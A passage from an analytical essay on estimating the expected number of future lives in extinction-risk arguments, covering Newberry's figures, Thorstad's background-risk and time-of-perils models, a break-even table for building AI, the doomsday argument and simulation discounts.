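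Newberry tests his conclusion on an imaginary "extremely conservative reader", who gives humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The reader also expects only a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds, each of which needs a billionth of the resources a biological person does. Newberry reports that the expected number of lives is still 10^28.

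His printed inputs give a much lower number. The model takes the biological population, subtracts the share of resources that goes to digital minds, and adds back the digital minds that this share supports:

Earth: 1 × 10^14 = 10^14 lives

Solar System: 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 lives

Effect of digital minds: 1 − 10^-12 + (10^-12 × 10^9) = 1.001

Digital minds therefore add only 0.1% to the total, which comes to about 10^23. That is 100,000 times lower than the published result.

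A misprinted exponent is unlikely, because Newberry also writes the number in words, as "10 billion billion billion". Rounding can't explain the gap either. His table rounds the length of the Solar System future up from the 25 million centuries in his text to 100 million, but using the lower figure would widen the gap.

One substitution does reproduce 10^28. If the share of resources going to digital minds were 10^-4, the same as the credence in settlement, instead of 10^-12, digital minds would multiply the population by 100,000:

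10^-4 × 10^27 × (10^-4 × 10^9) = 10^28

This could be a coincidence. Or the model may use a range for the efficiency of digital minds, of which the table shows only the middle value. Newberry used a Monte Carlo model, which draws many random values for each input and averages the results. If the exponent of the efficiency figure followed a bell curve centred on 9 with a standard deviation of about 2.6, the average efficiency would be 10^17 instead of 10^9, which is enough to close the gap. The model's answers would then vary from run to run, because rare draws from the top of the range would supply most of the average.

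Newberry links to the model on the Guesstimate website, and its cells would show which explanation is right, if either is. The printed tables alone aren't enough to tell whether the unexplained discrepancy is an error. An error would not be unusual. Ord and colleagues suggest a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake in each simple calculation, and cite audits that found errors in around 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors.

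The discrepancy matters for the claim that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. An extremely conservative reader's estimate would be above that minimum at 10^28 but below it at 10^23.

Newberry's headline figure is 10^30 expected lives across all scenarios, but he doesn't print the credences behind it. His table puts 10^54 digital minds in the affectable universe, so an expected total of 10^30 requires giving that future a probability of at most 10^-24. Yet he says that it would be unduly sceptical to consider travel between galaxies close to impossible, and he argues for a "non-negligible" credence in digital minds. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest future would contribute 10^45 lives, so 10^30 can't be the average of his table at the sort of credences he recommends. (It happens to equal his figure for digital minds in the Solar System alone.) The headline figure is probably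 closer to a minimum than to his best estimate.

### Choices that move the total

The formula needs the mean number of future lives because preventing extinction preserves every future in proportion to its probability. Using the median would lower N to 10^11 in the four-future example, and N would be the same whether the other 40% of the probability was on 10^14 lives or on 10^45. The median is still useful for describing what will probably happen.

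A geometric mean, which averages the exponents, gives 7 × 10^12 in the example. Greaves and MacAskill use one to combine two estimates of pandemic risk, explaining that the highest estimate would effectively determine the order of magnitude of an ordinary average. The largest scenario does the same to their estimate of N. N is an average over possible outcomes, whereas the pandemic figures are rival estimates of one risk. But rival estimates of N also exist, and the highest would determine the order of magnitude of their ordinary average too.

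Spreading probability evenly over a wide range matters less than it might seem, because the average depends mainly on the top of the range. Newberry assumes that humanity could reach anywhere from the 80 or so nearby galaxies to all 20 billion in the affectable universe, with every number equally likely. The average of that range is ten billion, although he gives about four billion. If every order of magnitude were equally likely, the average would be one billion.

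The same thing happens with N itself. Suppose someone knows only that N is between 30 billion and 10^58, and considers every order of magnitude equally likely. The median is about 10^34, but the mean is about 10^56. Someone who knows almost nothing about the exponent therefore gets an expected number close to the highest published figure.

Newberry also treats digital minds and space settlement as independent, and calls this conservative because digital minds would make settlement easier. He is right if that is the main connection between them. Suppose each has a 1% chance, and settlement means filling the Milky Way. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000, which adds 10^41 lives to the expected total. If settlement happens exactly when digital minds exist, the chance of both is 1%, which adds 10^43. If the two never occurred together, perhaps because only societies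 that banned digital minds were stable enough to fill a galaxy, the total would drop to about 10^34. But biological people would make up most of the total only if the chance of both were below about one in 100 billion.

The calculation also can't include every possible scenario. Newberry includes one only if there is a compelling reason to think it would significantly change the answer, so he leaves out, for example, a civilisation that loses the Earth and never gets beyond Mars. Such omissions are harmless for small futures but not for large ones, and it is easy to invent larger ones. If a civilisation could wait for the universe to cool and then do 10^30 times as much computing, Bostrom's 10^58 lives would become 10^88. A credence of 10^-20 in that scenario would contribute 10^68 lives to the mean, ten billion times as many as Bostrom's figure would contribute if it were certain. Adding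 ever larger scenarios in this way can leave the mean with no finite value.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest adding a "catchall" possibility to allow for futures people haven't imagined. But this catchall needs a number of lives as well as a probability. A 10% chance that something unforeseen leaves no one alive reduces N by a tenth, but a 10% chance of an unforeseen future larger than any listed could account for almost all of N.

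### What to publish with the number

Because one unlikely future can account for nearly all of the total, a published N should come with each future's probability, size and share of the total. Readers can then replace a probability they disagree with, or find an arithmetic error, without reconstructing the model. N should also come with the mean after removing the largest future. That figure shows how much the total depends on the least certain future, but it isn't a better estimate, because it treats a possible future as impossible.

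A range for N should come from varying the credences, particularly the one for the largest future. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a formal version of this, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. Each function gives its own N. If every N in the range leads to the same decision, nobody needs to choose one.

The inputs printed for Newberry's conservative reader give an expected total of 10^23 future lives. Without the scenario in which humanity settles the Solar System, the total falls to 10^14. If the reader's credence in that scenario could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 100, the total ranges from 10^19 to 10^25.

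## Correcting the number for the risks that remain

Averting one catastrophe doesn't secure the whole future. If an engineered pandemic doesn't kill everyone this century, a nuclear war or some technology that nobody has invented yet could do it in the next. Most of the futures in the estimates above last a million years or more, and humanity reaches the end of one only by surviving every danger along the way. Anyone who multiplies a small cut in this century's risk by the full 10^14 lives assumes that none of the other dangers will cause extinction.

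Those other dangers make up the background risk, the extinction risk that an action leaves in place. Allowing for it can lower N by several orders of magnitude if the risk stays high, or by almost nothing if it doesn't.

### What a safer century is worth if the risk never falls

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The chance of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Let V be the value of the whole future, including the present century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces exactly the same prospects again, so

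V = (1 − r) × (v + V)

which gives

V = v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and survival secures v + V, which equals v / r. The action is therefore worth

f × r × v / r = f × v

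The value of halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but protects a shorter future, and the two effects balance exactly. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

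That can still be a lot. With ten billion lives per century, a 10% cut in the risk is worth a billion lives. But a cut of one trillionth is worth a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The result is worse for pessimists if we measure the cut in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v if it is 2%. Thorstad concludes that believing in a high risk of extinction weakens the case for treating its prevention as astronomically important. Longer-lasting protection adds less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries adds 10v, while cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century forever adds only 0.56v.

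Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are worth more than this one. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the value of the nth century is proportional to n, n² or n³. Value could grow cubically if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed.

| Value of later centuries | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
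| Grows with n | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Grows with n² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Grows with n³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth could be much faster than this for a while, however. At three children per woman, people could fill the Solar System in about 18 centuries and then number 2 × 10^19 in each century. At 20% per century, humanity has a 1.8% chance of surviving that long, and those later centuries would then add

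0.8^18 × 2 × 10^19 / 0.2 = about 2 × 10^18 lives

With a constant ten billion people per century, the same risk gives an N of only 4 × 10^10. Thorstad rejects exponential growth as a long-run assumption because, at present rates of economic growth, income per person would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. That is a good argument against endless growth, but this population would grow by about 1.2% a year only until it reached the limits of the Sun's energy. His doubts about birth rates are a stronger objection to this path. Still, a one-in-a-million chance of it would add about two trillion lives, so a high constant risk keeps N in the tens of billions only if one is almost certain that the population won't grow enormously.

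### Mistaking one kind of risk for another

In his paper on the moral mathematics of existential risk, which also contains his argument about birth rates, Thorstad claims that published estimates contain two mistakes about risk.

One is to confuse cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time in the future, with period risk, the chance in a single stretch such as a century. Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives by assuming that it buys a 10^-8 chance of a billion-year future. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance of surviving them all is

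(1 − r)^10,000,000

For the chance of surviving a billion years to reach even 10^-8, the risk must average no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. If the risk is 20% today, it has to fall by a factor of about 110,000 and stay there. Subtracting 10^-8 from this century's risk alone, while later centuries stay at 20%, saves about 500 lives in expectation, assuming ten billion lives per century.

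This shows that Bostrom's cut in risk is much less modest than it sounds if the action itself has to make humanity safe for a billion years, but that safety could come from something else. The chance of lasting a billion years also rises steeply as the risk falls. It is about one in 100 million if the risk per century is 1.8 in a million, one in 22,000 if the risk is one in a million, and 37% if the risk is one in ten million. If there is a 1% chance that survivors of this century will face only the lowest of these risks, Bostrom's 100 million lives become roughly 600,000, a large correction but still far more than 500.

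A risk this low would probably require humanity to be able to survive mass extinctions, which come every 30 to 100 million years, or one to three times in a million centuries. Nautiluses have existed in some form for about 500 million years, so a lineage can last that long. But they are among the few survivors from an enormous number of lineages, and unlike humans, they have never faced risks from their own technology.

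The other mistake is to leave out background risk. Thorstad's example is Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the value of biosecurity, which assumes that humanity will last about as long as a typical species if a pandemic doesn't end it. The asteroid-deflection system discussed earlier shows how much this omission can matter. It costs $20 billion and removes a one-in-two-million chance of extinction. The table assumes ten billion lives in each century after this one and adds the eight billion people now alive.

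| Background risk per century | Future lives (N) | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10^10 | $830,000 |
| 2% | 4.9 × 10^11 | $80,000 |
| 0.1% | 10^13 | $4,000 |
| 0.01% | 10^14 | $400 |

The system saves lives more cheaply than bednets, which cost $4,000 per life, only if the background risk is below about 0.1% per century. Someone who accepts the original $400 figure implicitly accepts a background risk of about 0.01%.

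### If the danger passes

Few people who think extinction risk is high expect it to stay high forever. Many hold the time of perils hypothesis, the view that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The idea comes from Sagan, who imagined that many planetary civilisations discover how to destroy themselves and only some learn restraint in time.

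Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. The two dangerous centuries are worth 0.8v and 0.64v in expectation. Humanity has a 64% chance of getting through both, and the safe future beyond them is worth 9,999v. So

V = 0.8v + 0.64v + 0.64 × 9,999v = about 6,400v

A 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. The people saved by those two percentage points still have to survive the next century, so the cut is worth

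0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v = about 160v

Without the drop in risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The expectation of later safety therefore makes it 1,600 times more valuable.

The table gives the value of a 10% cut for other lengths of the dangerous period, always at 20% per century. The first three rows are Thorstad's, and I have added the last from his formula. (His text gives the figure of 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 16v.)

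| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| 0.0001% | 16,000v | 8,200v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

Thorstad draws two conditions from figures like these. The dangerous period must be short, and the later risk must be very low. He compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should spend a lot on protection, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

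The last row shows that the two conditions can partly compensate for each other. Humanity has only a 1.2% chance of surviving twenty dangerous centuries, but the cut is still worth 290v if the future afterwards is safe enough.

The low risk also has to last. Suppose the risk returns to 20% in one century out of every ten, perhaps because people keep inventing new weapons. The safe future is then worth about 49v instead of 9,999v, and the value of the 10% cut falls from 160v to 0.8v. Such relapses seem quite possible, since today's dangerous technologies are unlikely to be the last.

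### Reasons to expect lasting safety

The most familiar proposal for ending the danger is to settle other planets, so that a disaster on one would spare people on the others. Thorstad answers that this mainly protects against natural disasters, which are a small part of the risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to leave a Martian colony alone, and terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth might also get a pathogen to Mars.

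I think this reply works better for AI than for disease. A journey of several months is a long quarantine, and a self-sufficient colony could refuse to let ships land. Colonies many light years away would be better protected against both, since nothing could reach them without years of travel. But Thorstad is right that we won't have such colonies for many centuries, and a time of perils that lasts until then may be too long to help.

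Another hope is that people will become wise enough to handle their own power. Ord describes humanity as an adolescent that could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut the risk so much. He tests the idea on unity. If a country with 5% of the world's population started to care about everyone on Earth instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, but cutting the risk from 20% to 0.01% means reducing it by a factor of 2,000.

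The comparison is suggestive, but the two factors measure different things. Caring twenty times as much about a danger could reduce the risk far more than twentyfold if it led countries to sign and enforce a ban, or not at all if no defence existed. Thorstad does show that nobody has worked out how better institutions could bring the risk down to one in 10,000.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered such a path in 2020, using a model of economic growth in which consumption raises extinction risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they move workers and research from consumption into safety. Under a range of assumptions, the risk rises for a time and then falls exponentially towards zero, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

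Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils. He first objects that the greatest dangers, such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI, come from new technology, not consumption. Safety research also produces new technology. A system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it, and some of the people most worried about extinction oppose building one for that reason. He also notes that the result assumes the best possible division of resources. In practice, every country would rather let others pay for protection that benefits everyone, and the future people with the most to lose have no vote.

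The remaining possibility is that a superintelligent AI system, or a government using one, could detect and stop every attempt to build a dangerous pathogen or start a nuclear war. *High risk, low reward* sets this aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. Thorstad's case against the time of perils therefore leaves out an argument that many of his opponents would rely on.

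*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplies part of the missing argument by distinguishing risks that recur from risks that come with a transition. Nuclear war remains possible every year that countries keep the weapons, but the danger from building a superintelligence may be over once people have built one and survived. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, that danger never existed. In either case, assuming the same AI risk in every future century would overstate the total risk. The post adds that a benign "singleton", a single power with a permanent advantage over all its rivals, might also remove the other risks.

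This point affects the 20% figure too. Thorstad bases it on Ord's one in six, a median estimate of 19% from participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and a 50% estimate from the astronomer Martin Rees. All three concern the present century, and Rees's estimate is for the collapse of civilisation, from which people might recover. If a large part of the risk comes from the arrival of AI, these figures provide little evidence about the risk in the year 3000.

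### How far a small credence goes

According to *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Thorstad that a time of perils could be improbable and still account for most of the expected value. If one model warrants even 1% credence and implies extremely high stakes, the stakes are high in expectation, whatever the other models imply. To refute the argument for reducing extinction risk, Thorstad would therefore have to show that the probability of a time of perils is negligible, not just low.

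The two-century example gives a way to test this. With a credence c in the time of perils, and the rest in a constant 20% risk, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth

c × 160v + (1 − c) × 0.1v

At a credence of 1%, the expected value is 1.7v, which is 17 times what the constant-risk model gives but only about a hundredth of the full 160v. The two models contribute equally at a credence of about one in 1,600. If the later risk is one in ten million per century, the full value is 160,000v, and a 1% credence preserves 1,600v of it. So when the safe future is extremely long, a small credence restores most of the lost orders of magnitude, but only a small fraction of the value.

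The blogger Bentham's Bulldog takes the reply further. He gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10^52 happy people, for an expected 10^48 people. Lowering extinction risk by 10^-20 would then save 10^28 lives in expectation. Dividing that by 100 to allow for Thorstad's objections makes no practical difference.

Thorstad answered both in December 2025. He calls their move the "nontrivial probability gambit" because it assigns a substantial probability to a claim without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that future a probability below 10^-100. Competing claims about the far future can't all be true, so most of the specific ones must be very improbable.

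He also argues that the time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is now 10% to 20% per century, it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He says it isn't obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

Chappell replied in the comments that a time of carols is nowhere near as credible as a time of perils. He also said that he used the 1% to show readers who already hold a similar credence how expected value works, and that he wasn't trying to persuade anyone who considers the probability negligible.

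I think Chappell is right about the structure of the argument and Thorstad is right that it needs evidence. But Thorstad's list makes the required claim look more specific than it is. A long future doesn't require a high risk today. If the risk is already low, it only has to stay low, and a given absolute cut is then more valuable under Thorstad's own model. The later risk can also take any value below 0.01% per century. And people have an obvious motive to bring about a safer world, while nobody is working towards the carols. These considerations make 10^-15 look far too low to me, but they don't show that the right figure is 1% rather than 0.01%, a difference that changes N by a factor of a hundred.

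*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that the estimate was a subjective judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low. With a 5% to 10% chance, background risk lowers N by a little over one order of magnitude, compared with assuming that safety is certain.

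Thorstad has another answer, which he calls "shedding zeroes". Even if one objection alone can't defeat a number like 10^28, each may remove several orders of magnitude, and a defender who concedes a small probability at every step may eventually have no large number left. This is a fair warning to anyone who starts from 10^14, since removing two orders of magnitude for low birth rates and two for background risk would leave 10^10, about one or two more generations. Someone who starts from 10^52 can remove many more orders of magnitude before reaching that point. The deductions also have to be independent. If lasting safety and a lasting recovery in birth rates both depend on stable, well-run societies, multiplying their separate probabilities reduces the number too much.

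### Averaging over different rates of loss

Uncertainty about the background risk raises N, because a low risk adds far more centuries than a high one removes. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics for the British government, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the 0.1% figure was at least ten times too high.

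If the two rates, 0.1% and 0.01% a year, are equally likely, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is 18%, the average of its chances under each rate. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that Ng's lower rate is right. Averaging the rates instead gives 0.055% a year and a 0.4% chance of survival, which is wrong because humanity faces one rate or the other.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds this kind of uncertainty into his paper on the "epistemic challenge" to longtermism, the worry that we can't predict the effects of our actions far enough ahead. His model asks how long an action keeps making a difference. Suppose someone prevents an extinction this century. A later extinction would end the benefit. So would an event that would have produced a similar civilisation anyway, such as another intelligent species taking humanity's place. If events of either kind happen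 at a constant yearly rate s, the chance that the action still matters after t years is e^(−st), and its total value is

change in probability × ∫ value at time t × e^(−st) dt

If the value per year is constant, the total is proportional to 1/s, where s is the yearly rate of the remaining risk. At a rate of one in 1,000 a year, the difference lasts 1,000 years on average, which is 10^11 lives at ten billion per century. At one in a million, it lasts a million years on average, which is 10^14 lives. Someone who thinks the two rates are equally likely should use about 5 × 10^13, half the higher figure.

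Tarsney also considers a civilisation that settles space at a constant speed, so that its value grows with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/s^4, so making s a thousand times lower makes the total a trillion times larger. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in the lower rate would contribute a thousand times as much to the expected total as near-certainty in the higher one. Thorstad points out that a late start to the expansion would reduce these totals. They would also level off once settlers ran out of reachable galaxies, but by then N would be enormous.

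Tarsney's approach, unlike the constant-risk model, accounts for the fact that a benefit can fade even if humanity survives. The benefit of an action that only postpones a catastrophe fades quickly. If a treaty stops a dangerous experiment this year but someone carries it out next year, the treaty has gained one more year of life rather than the 10^14 lives that a permanent ban might have saved.

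### If AI is what ends the danger

An AI system that could end the time of perils would have a benefit on the same scale as the harm of extinction, because it would turn a short expected future into a long one rather than just prevent one disaster. In the earlier comparison between building AI and never building it, N_A, the size of the future with AI, could therefore be much larger than N_0, the size without it.

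Suppose that other dangers carry a 2% risk per century as long as people don't build advanced AI. That future is worth 49v. If people do build it, AI has a chance p of killing everyone at the start. If it doesn't, it has some chance of lowering all later risk to 0.01% per century, and otherwise the risk stays at 2%. The table shows the highest p at which building AI has more expected value than never building it.

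| Chance that surviving AI brings lasting safety | Value of the future if humanity survives AI | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49v | 0% |
| 0.1% | 59v | 17% |
| 1% | 149v | 67% |
| 10% | 1,044v | 95% |
| 100% | 9,999v | 99.5% |

A 1% chance of lasting safety is apparently enough to justify a two-in-three chance of killing everyone. This applies Chappell's argument to the benefits of AI instead of the benefits of caution. Anyone who accepts an argument based on a small credence in one case needs a reason to reject it in the other.

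The table's figures are so high because they leave out any route to safety without AI. If better institutions or space settlement had a 10% chance of achieving the same result, the future without AI would also be worth 1,044v. An AI that offers the same 10% chance would then be worth building only if p is zero. If it offers 20%, the break-even p is 49%. The verdict therefore depends less on the size of the safe future than on how much AI raises the chance of reaching it.

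The table also doesn't support building AI quickly. Suppose AI built now has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise certainly end the danger. Waiting a century would lose about 2% of the future to other risks, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. A longer safe future raises the value of both options in the same proportion, so it strengthens the case for eventually having safe AI but not the case for hurrying.

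All of this assumes that AI risk comes only once. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, the cumulative risk is about 10% after ten generations and 63% after a hundred. A permanent singleton, a single power that nobody can ever challenge, could stop anyone from building the next generation. But it could also become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, so p should include the chance of that too.

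## Checking the number against probability arguments for a smaller future

Even after a correction for background risk, N stays enormous for anyone who gives lasting safety even a small chance. We can also check N by asking how surprising our own position would be if it were correct. If 10^24 people are still to come, everyone born so far belongs to the first ten-trillionth of humanity, and people alive today help decide whether the rest will exist. This apparent coincidence is the basis for several arguments that the future is smaller than estimated, or that we have less influence over it.

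### The doomsday argument

The best known probability argument for a smaller future is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. It treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently reached a similar argument.

About 10^11 people have been born so far, so someone born today has a birth rank, or place in the order of births, of about 10^11. A random draw has a 5% chance of landing in the first 5% of all births. A rank of 10^11 falls in the first 5% if the total is above

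10^11 / 0.05 = 2 × 10^12

So if more than two trillion people will ever live, we are in a position that at most one person in 20 occupies.

Carter and Leslie's version starts from the odds a person already accepts. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, compares a total of 100 billion people with one of 100 trillion. He supposes that someone who has considered all the ordinary evidence about extinction is 95% confident in the larger total. Any particular birth rank is 1,000 times more probable if only 100 billion people ever live, so the odds go from 19 to 1 for the larger total to about 53 to 1 against it, and the person's confidence in it falls from 95% to under 2%.

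The shift is greater when the totals are further apart. Suppose that totals of 10^12 and 10^24 seem equally likely at first. A given rank has a probability of 10^-12 on the smaller total and 10^-24 on the larger, so the odds become 10^12 to 1 for the smaller. The expected total is then

(about 1) × 10^12 + 10^-12 × 10^24 = 2 × 10^12

Before the shift, the expected total population was 5 × 10^23, nearly all of it from the larger future. Now the two futures contribute equally, because the argument divides each future's probability by its total population, and the expected value then multiplies by that population again. A future's contribution to the mean therefore depends on its prior probability and hardly at all on its size.

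The table applies this to the four invented futures used earlier, adding the 10^11 people already born to each total.

| Future | Probability before | Probability after | Lives added to the mean before | Lives added after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking population on Earth | 60% | 99.9% | 6 × 10^10 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| Stable population on Earth | 35% | 0.12% | 3.5 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| People throughout the Solar System | 4.9% | 2 × 10^-17 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
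| Digital minds throughout the Milky Way | 0.1% | 3 × 10^-37 | 10^42 | 3 × 10^8 |

The mean falls from 10^42 to about 2.3 × 10^11. Despite the argument's name, the lower number doesn't require a catastrophe, because if birth rates stay low, most of the people who will ever live have already been born, and our place among them is unremarkable.

An N of 2.3 × 10^11 is still large enough to justify the thirty-year delay to AI discussed earlier, even with a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes. It is far too small to make the asteroid-deflection system better than bednets. But both comparisons take the risks as given, and anyone who accepts the shift should also raise their estimate of the probability of early extinction.

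### Replies to the doomsday argument

One of Newberry's three replies is that the expected number of people is infinite in the random-draw version. The chance that the total exceeds k times the number born so far is 1/k. This is a Pareto distribution, which has no finite mean if nothing limits the total.

This is correct, but it gives little support for a large N. Each extra order of magnitude in the maximum possible total adds only about 230 billion people to the mean. With a maximum of 10^58, the mean is about 10^13, compared with 10^56 from the earlier even spread over the same range.

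Newberry also replies that the argument provides only a starting estimate, which other evidence can revise. This reply works against the random-draw version but not against Mogensen's example, where the 95% confidence already includes the other evidence.

His remaining reply is that the argument is contested and that the self-indication assumption would cancel it. On this assumption, a person should consider a world more probable in proportion to how many people it contains, because a world with more people had more chances to include that person. In the two-total example, this multiplies the odds of the larger future by 10^12. Learning one's birth rank then divides those odds by 10^12, which returns N to its original value.

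The self-indication assumption has a strange consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrated with the example of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their options to two theories, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos and the other a trillion times as many. A cheap experiment could settle the question, but the philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Few people would cancel the experiment for that reason, but defenders of the assumption answer that the alternatives are worse. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rival view commits its holders to the doomsday argument and to even stranger conclusions.

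Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, answers the argument differently. In his example, there is a known 50% chance that 10^11 people will ever live and a 50% chance that 10^17 will, and you learn that you are the 70 billionth. He argues that known chances should guide people who already know where they are in the world, just as the chance of heads guides a bet on a coin toss. You should therefore still give each future a 50% probability after learning your rank.

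This implies that someone with no idea who or when they were should have been almost certain of the larger future. Thomas accepts that, since nobody has reliable intuitions about such a bizarre state of ignorance. The shift toward a smaller future would follow if the 50% described that person's beliefs.

Published probabilities of extinction and space settlement come from people who know they live in the 21st century. If Thomas's approach extends to such judgements, as he suggests it can, applying the doomsday shift to them would count our early position twice. This is a better defence of N than Newberry's infinite mean, and it applies directly to the numbers people put into the formula.

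The Sleeping Beauty puzzle can help readers find out which side they are on. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer one third and "halfers" answer one half. Dieks (2007) argues that thirders should reject the doomsday argument and that halfers should accept that doom is imminent. He thinks the halfers are wrong. Thomas's principle also gives one third.

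### Who belongs in the draw

A random draw needs a population to draw from, called the reference class. Bostrom objects that the doomsday argument depends on strong assumptions about this class. Mogensen finds the objection weak, because all reasoning from frequencies requires choosing a class, and people still learn from frequencies.

The choice of reference class matters a lot for estimates that include digital minds. Suppose that a trillion biological people live in total, followed by 10^54 digital minds. If only biological people belong in the class, our birth rank is equally probable whether or not those people ever build digital minds, so the argument gives no reason to doubt the 10^54. If digital minds also belong in the class, our rank is 10^42 times less probable in the future that contains them. Anyone who counts digital minds as future people when estimating N would need a reason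 to leave them out of the class, such as the fact that a digital mind could easily tell that it wasn't an early human.

A reader who can't settle these disputes should average the results, weighted by their confidence in each. In the four-future example, someone who is 99% confident in the doomsday argument still gives 1% weight to the original 10^42 lives, so the mean is about 10^40. Even this small doubt restores most of the orders of magnitude that the argument removed. If a decision looks wrong at 2 × 10^11 lives and right at 10^40, the case for it depends on that 1%, and anyone recommending it should say so.

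### An argument from our importance

Mogensen rejects the doomsday argument, but he thinks a similar argument succeeds. Suppose that ten billion people live through the time of perils and can affect whether humanity survives, and that nobody else will ever have as much at stake. If humanity dies out after 100 billion people, those ten billion are the most important 10% of everyone who ever lived. If 100 trillion people live, they are the top 0.01%. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be that important in the short future, so 95% confidence in the long future again falls below 2%.

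Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption can't cancel this shift as well. The assumption makes populous worlds more probable, but the mere fact that we live at a place and time that exist in either future has already cancelled that increase, so using the assumption again would be double counting.

He considers whether we might be less unusual than we seem. If the risk of extinction stayed at 15% per century forever, later people would face similar stakes, but humanity would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 3,000 years. He leans instead towards the view that people today have far less power over the long-run future than they think. He doesn't know whether work on extinction risk would still be a priority after that correction.

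This answer doesn't change N, but it lowers the formula's other main term, the change in probability. It would weaken both the case for slowing AI down and the case for using AI to escape other dangers. A reader who thinks it has a 50% chance of being right should roughly halve their estimate of how much an action changes extinction risk.

### If we might be living in a simulation

A civilisation with enough computing power to run 10^58 lives could use some of it to simulate its own past. If simulations of this century contain more people than the real century did, we are probably in one of them. Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) applies this to the value of the far future. Most simulations would probably be short, since short ones need less computing. Preventing extinction inside a short simulation would not protect a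 vast future, but relieving someone's suffering today does good whether or not we are simulated.

The discount can be written as a correction to N. Let E be the number of real people in our position, about 10^10, and let F be the share of future lives that take place in simulations of periods like ours. (Tomasik's own version counts animals too.) The chance that we are outside a simulation is E / (E + F × N), so the number of future lives we can expect to affect is

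N × E / (E + F × N)

However large N is, the adjusted number of lives can never exceed E / F. Tomasik suggests 10^-6 for F, which gives a ceiling of 10^16 lives. Values of 10^24 and 10^58 for N both shrink to 10^16, while a value of 10^14 shrinks by only 1%.

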